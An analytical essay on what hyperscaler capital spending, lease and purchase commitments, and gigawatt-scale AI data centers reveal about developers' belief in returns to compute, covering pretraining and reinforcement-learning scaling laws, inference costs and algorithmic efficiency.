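# What gigawatt-scale AI data centers reveal about developers' belief in returns to compute

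## What has been built, ordered and promised since 2024

A gigawatt-scale AI data center is a building, or more often a campus, that draws about a billion watts of electricity to train and run AI models. In 2024 no AI site came near that size. Since then a handful of American companies have built sites that approach it and have ordered many more. Most of the money comes from Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five main hyperscalers (companies that own very large data centers). Their combined capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, was $226 billion in 2024. Based on the figures in Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), it will more than triple by the end of 2026.

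Many observers take spending on this scale as evidence that AI developers expect more computing power to keep producing better models. They reason that the companies know more about AI than outsiders do and would be unlikely to spend so much otherwise. But a company might also build because customers are already waiting to use existing models, because a rival is building, or because most of the money at risk belongs to someone else. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also do not always pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly tenants. What the spending shows about developers' beliefs therefore depends first on how much money has been spent and on what terms the rest has been promised.

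### Compute, and what a gigawatt contains

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, and the term also refers to the chips that do it. Training produces a model by having many thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the trained model, whether for a paying customer or in the developer's own research. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so the size of a data center does not reveal which one its owner plans to use it for.

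Builders measure these sites in watts because the electrical connection outlasts several generations of chips. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could power about 7,700 racks, or 550,000 chips, before accounting for cooling and electrical losses, which take a fair share. The rest of the site is transformers, backup generators, cooling equipment and cables.

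Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. That is a seller's estimate and more than a year old, but the proportions look about right. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard of hyperscaler spending, Alphabet put roughly 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. Alphabet expects the former to last about six years and the data centers anywhere from seven to 40, so most of the money goes into equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly. The Census Bureau's figures look so small beside the company totals because they count the buildings and leave out the servers and racks inside (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings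 hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

Ownership varies. A hyperscaler may own the whole site, or rent the building from a landlord and fill it with its own servers. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own data centers and sell computing time, sometimes to the hyperscalers, which count those payments as running costs, not capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four such companies and Elon Musk's xAI together invested about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, on top of what the big five reported. Bondholders and private funds finance many of the landlords.

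Among the frontier developers, Google DeepMind belongs to a hyperscaler and can use its parent's machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic sign contracts for theirs. These two companies account for more than $1 trillion of the big cloud providers' roughly $2 trillion order backlog, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a post on the reliability of AI services. The same gigawatt can easily be counted three times in such totals, as OpenAI's promise to pay Oracle, Oracle's promise to pay a landlord and the landlord's debt to a bank.

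### Yearly spending

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The columns through the first 2026 forecast come from Wachter and Wachter, who took the figures for past years from annual reports. The last column is the guidance Fitzgerald collected in October 2026, which does not cover Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast by June | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
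| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (four firms) |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, rose by half in 2024 and by more than two thirds in 2025, and is on course to roughly double in 2026. If Oracle's $65 billion still holds, the five-firm total for 2026 is now close to $800 billion. Wachter and Wachter's own figure is lower and equals 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The ratio is approximate because it compares the companies' worldwide spending with the GDP of one country.

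Not all of this spending is on AI, so its rise since 2023 is a better guide to AI investment than its level. The about $150 billion of 2022 and 2023 also paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Amazon still runs a very large delivery business, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

The rows are also not directly comparable. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their "2025" misses the second half of that year, when all the companies' spending was climbing. Differences in how the figures treat leases matter more. Accountants treat a finance lease as a purchase on credit because the tenant takes on most of the asset's useful life. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on such leases in its capex, while Alphabet's figures include only cash purchases. Wachter and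 Wachter describe Microsoft's figures as including finance leases, but this seems to be wrong for the past years. The $65 billion for 2025 matches the cash purchases of property and equipment in Microsoft's annual report, and the company reported about $88 billion with finance leases included. The 2026 forecast does appear to include them. Counting finance leases in both years, Microsoft's spending comes closer to doubling than tripling, and the growth of the five-firm total in 2026 drops from 98% to under 90%.

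In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier and, by Fitzgerald's calculation, also equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Their capex guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion. The companies' own statements support their individual figures where they give a number. Amazon told analysts in October to expect about $220 billion. Alphabet raised its range to $195–205 billion in July (S&P Global, 2026) and left it there in October. Meta reported $34.9 billion for the quarter and forecast $135–145 billion for the year (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Microsoft's figure is the hardest to confirm because its filings contain no annual capex guidance, so the estimate relies on what executives say on calls.

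The four firms had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and matching their third-quarter spending in the fourth would bring them within the range of this guidance. They have mostly raised their guidance through the year. In February they expected to spend about $650 billion, as Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported. Microsoft made the one recent cut, of $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

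### Spent, owed, optional, announced

Headlines about AI investment often quote a figure several times larger than anything in the table. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 30 October 2026) relays a Bloomberg count of what the five hyperscalers have promised to pay in coming years, which is different from what they have spent. A binding commitment is a contract that the company must pay even if it turns out not to need the capacity. Such contracts mostly stay off the balance sheet until the chips arrive or the lease begins. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) compares them to a signed agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers, which no bank would list beside the mortgage even though the rent will still fall due.

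Bloomberg's total consists of $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. Alphabet told investors in October that it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations, which confirms its share at about $1.08 trillion. Microsoft's purchase figures date from June, when it last updated them.

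The $3.2 trillion total is sound, but it includes spending on things other than AI data centers, such as some of Meta's consumer gadgets and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Part of Alphabet's purchases are inventory for AI chips that it sells to other companies, so they won't add to its own compute. The payments also run over very different periods. A little under half of Meta's total is rent on data centers that have yet to open, on leases of up to 30 years. Comparing such a sum with one year's capex is not very informative, and adding the two is worse because a chip order counts as a commitment until delivery and as capex afterwards, so the same chips can be counted twice. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, published in the summer, listed Amazon's $220 billion capex budget for the year alongside the other firms' long-term contracts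 as if they were comparable.

Another total of about $3 trillion was already circulating by then. In August the *Wall Street Journal* examined the filings of nine companies. 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives a similar total, with $1.2 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in purchases. The nine include Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which sell chips to the hyperscalers. When Nvidia orders components for processors that Microsoft has ordered from it, both orders are counted. The five-firm count avoids that particular overlap and is the better one to use.

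The speed at which these commitments have grown is harder to explain away than their size. Leases that the five firms had signed but not begun rose from $231 billion at the end of 2024 to $662 billion a year later, according to Moody's Ratings (2026). By August 2026, Murugaboopathy of Reuters put them at $1.09 trillion, nearly four times the lease liabilities already on the companies' books. Bloomberg's figure in October was $1.3 trillion. Purchase commitments have climbed as well. Alphabet's rose by more than $110 billion in a single quarter, to $811 billion at the end of June.

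Some capacity that looks committed is optional. The best-documented case is Meta's Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion from bond investors. Meta has agreed to rent the campus for four years from 2029, with the right to extend to 20, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026). Meta discloses a commitment of about $12.3 billion, less than half of what the bondholders lent. It has also promised to make up investors' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are out, an arrangement known as a backstop, but it records no liability for that promise because it thinks the payment unlikely. Meta could therefore end up owing more than the disclosed figure, though it is not obliged to pay the full 20 years of rent.

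The property news site GlobeSt (2026) reports that hyperscalers now often sign five-year leases, where ten to 15 years used to be normal. The shorter terms alone don't show whether these companies are unsure that they will keep needing more compute or doubt that today's buildings will suit the chips of 2032.

Announced spending plans are not binding. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate project in January 2025 was not a binding commitment at the time, and neither is most of what companies now say about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" that year, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will likely spend a combined trillion dollars. Wachter and Wachter put the total for five firms at $1.09 trillion, but this is their own estimate from contracts and revenue targets, and no company had filed formal capex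 guidance for 2027 when they wrote. These statements deserve much less weight than a signed lease, but they deserve some, because executives who miss their targets have to explain themselves to shareholders.

### What is running now

The computing capacity in operation is still modest compared with these sums. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data center, at an estimated 946 megawatts. That figure covers only the computing equipment, so the site probably draws more than a gigawatt with cooling included. At Huang's price of around $55 billion per gigawatt, the four firms' 2026 guidance would pay for about 13 gigawatts if all the money went into new AI sites, but some of it goes elsewhere. Anthropic alone has a commitment for five gigawatts of Amazon's chips, more than five times the estimate for Colossus 2, with deliveries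 building up from 2027.

Spending can also produce a building that provides no compute. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a survey of the 2025 construction boom, mentions two data centers in Silicon Valley that sat idle because the local utilities could not connect them to the grid.

The computing power of AI chips sold has grown faster than spending. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold a year. Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% in 2025 and is roughly doubling in 2026. Much of the gap comes from better chips, which deliver more calculation per dollar. Growth in compute has nonetheless slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, even as spending rose sharply. Each doubling now costs buyers far more than it did three years ago.

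## What returns to compute are, from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Paying more for each doubling of compute makes sense if the doubling yields enough capability, meaning how well models perform tasks, or enough revenue. People who treat the data centers as evidence about AI usually have capability in mind, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* summarizes their view: "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress." The belief at issue is the slightly narrower one that a developer who uses several times more compute for its next models will get clearly more capable ones, and that this will stay true for as long as the chips now on order remain useful. Someone could hold that belief and still doubt that customers would pay for the improvement.

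Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has held a general form of the belief since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, he told Patel that clever techniques matter much less than a short list of inputs. Raw compute is only one of the seven items on the list, so even a strong believer like Amodei doesn't claim that chips alone are enough. The others are the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement at any scale, and two items that concern numerical stability.

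### The pretraining curve

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same measurement on another scale, roughly as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A scaling law is a curve fitted to such results, and the usual form for compute is:

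L(C) = E + k / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used for training. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself and which no model can remove. The loss above E is the reducible loss. The constants k and α come from fitting the curve to a series of training runs.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Developers had been enlarging models much faster than datasets, and Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter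 model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as a model four times its size but outperformed it because it trained on far more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who all worked on the 2020 paper, later co-founded Anthropic.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by 10^0.05, or 1.12, cutting it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Doubling the compute removes 3.4%, and halving the reducible loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times more compute. These percentages depend heavily on how high the floor is. The 2020 fit had no floor (E was zero), so its 11% applies to the whole loss. The Chinchilla constants include a floor and imply an exponent nearer 0.15 for the loss above it, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of a much smaller quantity.

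### What a lower loss is worth

More compute can be worth buying even as each addition reduces loss by less, because customers pay for finished work. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 1% of steps finishes the job 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 90%. Loss does not convert into step errors this neatly, but the example shows how a small gain in average accuracy can make a model useful enough for a company to pay for.

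The developer also pays for training once and sells the result many times. If it has $20 billion in yearly sales at a 50% margin, a $1 billion training run that raises sales by 10% pays for itself in a year. The spending is also less risky than most research, because small runs help predict the results of large ones. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

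None of this predicts revenue. The scaling law does not even predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Revenue also depends on other unknowns, including how quickly companies adopt the model and what rivals charge for one as good.

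Anthropic is the most favorable example for people who believe in returns to compute. Amodei told Patel that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. Revenue has grown faster than compute spending, but the comparison doesn't show how much revenue an extra chip brought in, because Anthropic's methods and products were also improving.

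### How a reinforcement learning run spends compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup in which one group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the model.

In their basic set-up, the current model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 math problems at every step. A checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and the software subtracts the average mark for that problem's 16 solutions from each solution's mark. Training then makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The updated model writes the next batch, and the process repeats for thousands of steps.

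Writing the attempts is inference, so part of an RL run resembles serving a model to a very heavy user. RL also gets little feedback for its compute. The 768 solutions in a batch can run to about 14,000 tokens each, or 11 million in all, but they yield only 768 marks, whereas in pretraining each token would have provided its own correction. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, their differences from the average are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues discard such problems, and permanently retire any that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty as well as chips. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's note.

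### What OpenAI and xAI reported

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with a chart of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against RL compute on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord recovered the scale from the tick marks and found that 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%.

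A chart from the launch of o3 in 2025, which used another version of the test, covered the three tenfold increases in compute already shown for o1 and added a fourth. By Ord's reading, scores rose from about 26% to 88% over all four. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart for Grok 4 in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in RL compute over Grok 3 at around tenfold, similar to the step from o1 to o3. Until then, RL had used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

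These charts are good evidence that more RL compute produced better scores on competition mathematics. But they came from product launches, and each showed results for a method the developer had chosen, on a test that suits RL well. Outsiders could not tell from them whether the gains were predictable.

### An S-curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of them then at Meta, set out to make RL predictable in the way pretraining is. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 steps measured the share of attempts at those that succeeded. A power law fitted this pass rate poorly, partly because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. They used an S-shaped curve, written here with M for the midpoint:

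R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. M is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 2, close to the value reported for the paper's best method in one comparison, the run has made 80% of its gain at twice M and 99% at ten times M. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling.

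They then tested the curve on runs that had not finished. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's later scores were close to the prediction. A larger model, fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours, stayed close to its forecast up to 45,000. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated the error in the curve's ceiling at about 0.02.

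Methods differed a lot in where they levelled off. The combined recipe, ScaleRL, reached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than the DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax recipes the team tested. In an earlier comparison, doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting some chips keep generating solutions while others updated the model mostly helped the run reach the same ceiling sooner. Longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer relying on quick tests could choose the wrong method.

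This is somewhat encouraging for a company planning a data center. The forecasts were accurate, but they extended the observed range only two- or threefold, on small models and mostly on mathematics. The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Under those conditions returns to RL compute run out, so a developer who expects them to continue must also expect larger models, new tasks and better methods.

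### Ord's case that RL buys capability inefficiently

Ord accepts that RL works but argues that it is about to become unaffordable. On OpenAI's o1 chart, giving the model 100 times longer to think raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while accuracy rose half as steeply over a 100-fold increase in RL training. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more RL training. That figure assumes an S-curve, and extending the RL line straight gives about 4,000 times.

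To compare RL with pretraining, Ord first converts pretraining compute into inference compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, and Ord cites two estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes a thousandfold increase in inference. He again doubles the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, and gets a million times more RL compute for one generation's worth of progress. This figure combines rough equivalences from different tests, one of them an experiment with the board game Hex, and Ord offers it as an educated guess.

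He attributes the poor scaling to how little information the feedback carries. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the most a model can learn from one token at 16 bits early in pretraining and a few bits later. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit and arrives only after thousands of tokens.

RL nonetheless seemed to deliver gains for little extra compute in 2024 and 2025 because it started with so little. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount, or by 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, as in Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, a 5.5-fold increase. After that, a tenfold increase in RL requires nearly ten times as much total compute. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more step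 requiring relatively little extra compute might remain, and that AI companies "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

Khatri and colleagues' results provide one answer to Ord, although they were not written as a reply. Ord measures the slope of a particular method on particular models, and better methods or larger models shift the curve. He counters that rival companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them had found a much steeper curve. That was a fair inference in 2025, but it could not rule out a better method later.

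A few months later, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same scaling in RL as in pretraining, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, not only math contests. Ord's charts are also logarithmic, so the two disagree less directly than it sounds. They differ over how much each tenfold increase improves performance and how many more such increases a company can afford, and Amodei gave no figures for either.

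They also differ on breadth. RL is easiest where software can check the answer. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Amodei thinks training on many checkable tasks will carry over to the others, much as pretraining improved when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. He says he already sees a good deal of this, and his remaining doubt is about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

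The evidence since Ord wrote is mixed. Epoch AI measures frontier progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from the start of large-scale RL, though other people credit the later one to AI help with coding. Progress didn't stall when the cheap increases should have been ending. Whether this counts against Ord's slope depends on how much compute the newer models used, and Anthropic has since released a surprising figure on that.

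### Capability without a lower loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that most other techniques harness that intelligence. He proposed loss as a shared measure for deciding when companies should hold back. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of objections.

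His main one is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. The table gives figures from the note as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
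| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that is about a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5, a larger model, cut the loss by 3% and scored ten points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

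The 22-point gain overstates the effect of RL training alone. The o-series models also generate much longer reasoning before answering, so part of the gain comes from the extra compute used on each question. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with "much" of the gain, which is about the strongest claim these numbers support.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well, capability scores still rose over time at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, around half of their recent progress would have come without any improvement in loss, though Ivanov is unsure that it does.

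Pretraining, which Ord had described as stalled, is improving again at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss stayed nearly flat for the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.3 onward the loss falls sharply, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a lower loss still. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI tested on a small sample of text. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model from November also combines a steep drop in loss with a clear jump in capability over Anthropic's best released model, which makes an artifact less likely.

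Better algorithms also lower the loss, however, so a falling loss does not prove high returns to compute. On the same day as Kaplan's note, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited many recent gains to algorithms and not just to more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes, from McCandlish's follow-up, that the figure includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov cautioned that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

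Ord puts pretraining in the o3 era at around 10²⁵ operations. A total under 10²⁶, including RL, is less than ten times that. Anthropic did not get its gains by scaling RL a hundredfold or a thousandfold from o3-era levels, so Ord may well be right that doing so would be a poor use of money, but he was too pessimistic about how much models could improve without it.

### Thinking longer and experimenting more

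Compute also makes a model more capable after training ends, by letting it reason longer or make several attempts and choose among them. Ord finds that 100 times more inference compute often raises a model's score on a reasoning test from about 20% to 80%. He finds this for o1, for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, though some models level off earlier. Most of the first reasoning models' improvement over ordinary models came from reasoning about 30 times longer, after RL had made the extra reasoning useful.

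This return has very different costs from a better-trained model. A developer pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking on every question from every user. If a million customers each want ten times more thinking, the developer needs ten times as many chips to serve them. In the paper version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects most future gains from RL methods to depend on raising the number of reasoning tokens by orders of magnitude. If he is right, developers have reason to want enormous data centers even if they never run a much larger training job.

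Epoch AI argues, in a piece summarized by gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), that the added cost of longer thinking is temporary. If costs fall 5-10x every year, an answer that uses a hundred times as much thinking will cost the same as today's answers within two to three years. This argument holds for any fixed level of performance, but not for a company that keeps lengthening the thinking because it wants the best available performance every year.

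Research is another use of compute, and probably the hardest to value. Khatri and colleagues' largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, while their whole study took over 400,000, most of them used to learn which methods were worth scaling. At Anthropic, a single large run seems to take a far smaller share of the total. An Nvidia H100 chip manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140–210 million at $2–3 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. By this rough arithmetic, one such run would account for about 2% of that spending. The rest covers experiments, other models and customers, in proportions Anthropic does not disclose.

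So a company may need many chips even if its final training run is small. According to IT之家, McCandlish called compute an important foundation for research and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Pachocki thinks a burst of algorithmic discoveries could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica. AI systems that do research run on the same hardware as other AI work, so a company that expects them to be productive has another reason to buy it. No public scaling law describes this return, though. Outsiders can see the spending and the improved models, but they can't tell how much another billion dollars of experiments would add.

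### When the same performance keeps getting cheaper

In the Epoch AI report *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, but the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

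Estimates of this kind vary considerably depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also measure prices, which fall both when the technology improves and when sellers accept thinner margins or losses.

To the extent that a 13-fold decline comes from better software, it leaves some installed chips idle unless customers want more or better output. If all of it did, customers who wanted only last year's quality in last year's quantity would need a thirteenth of the chips. But some of the decline comes from newer hardware, which does nothing for chips already installed, and many buyers move up to better models or find new uses when prices fall. Anthropic's revenue could hardly have grown tenfold a year otherwise. That growth is evidence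 about demand, however, and the pretraining curve would look the same if the demand disappeared.

The effect on capability depends on the kind of efficiency. In the simplest case, a better algorithm multiplies the value of all compute by some factor S, and the scaling law becomes:

L(C) = E + k / (S × C)^α

Doubling S lets a developer reach the same loss with half the chips. If the developer keeps all its chips, the reducible loss falls by 3.4%, exactly as if it had bought twice as many. The next tenfold increase in chips still removes 11% of the remaining reducible loss, so the case for buying them is about as good as before. This kind of efficiency gain substitutes for extra chips, usually at a much lower cost.

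Other algorithms work better the more compute they have, which makes each additional chip more valuable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which an improved model design is worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times the compute in a run of 10²⁵. In the scaling law, those numbers would raise an exponent of 0.05 to about 0.056, so a tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 12% instead of 11%. The gain per tenfold increase is small, but it applies to every later purchase of compute. The difference between the two kinds of algorithm is clearer in RL. Keeping the generating chips busy gets a run to its performance ceiling with less compute, while the precision fix raised the ceiling, so more compute kept helping past the point where it had previously stopped.

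Chien-Ping Lu argues in *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) that continued scaling has always needed both chips and efficiency. On the classical curves, each improvement takes a multiple of all the compute used so far. Lu calculates that without efficiency gains, advanced performance could require millennia of training or impossibly large fleets of chips. Progress can stay close to exponential if efficiency keeps doubling at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. With the exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 20 doublings of compute and efficiency combined. If training compute doubled every nine months, the recent pace of chip sales, that would take 15 years. If algorithmic efficiency also doubled every nine months, it would take seven and a half.

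## How spending can reveal a belief

Outsiders cannot see most of the AI companies' own experiments, so they try to infer the companies' beliefs from their purchases. A revealed belief is one that an observer infers from actions that require some sacrifice, rather than from statements. Data centers cost far more than talk about the future of AI, so the purchases seem the better guide. Economists have made inferences like this since the 1930s, and the problem they ran into applies to AI companies almost unchanged.

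### From choices to beliefs

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to the chooser's mind. Saying that a shopper prefers apples to oranges would mean only that she buys apples when she could have bought oranges for the same money. An observer who sees what she buys at many different prices and incomes can rule out some of the things she might buy at prices nobody has tried yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not accept Samuelson's definition and still tend to think of preferences as mental. But they kept the practice of inferring a buyer's preferences from purchases, which they call revealed preference analysis.

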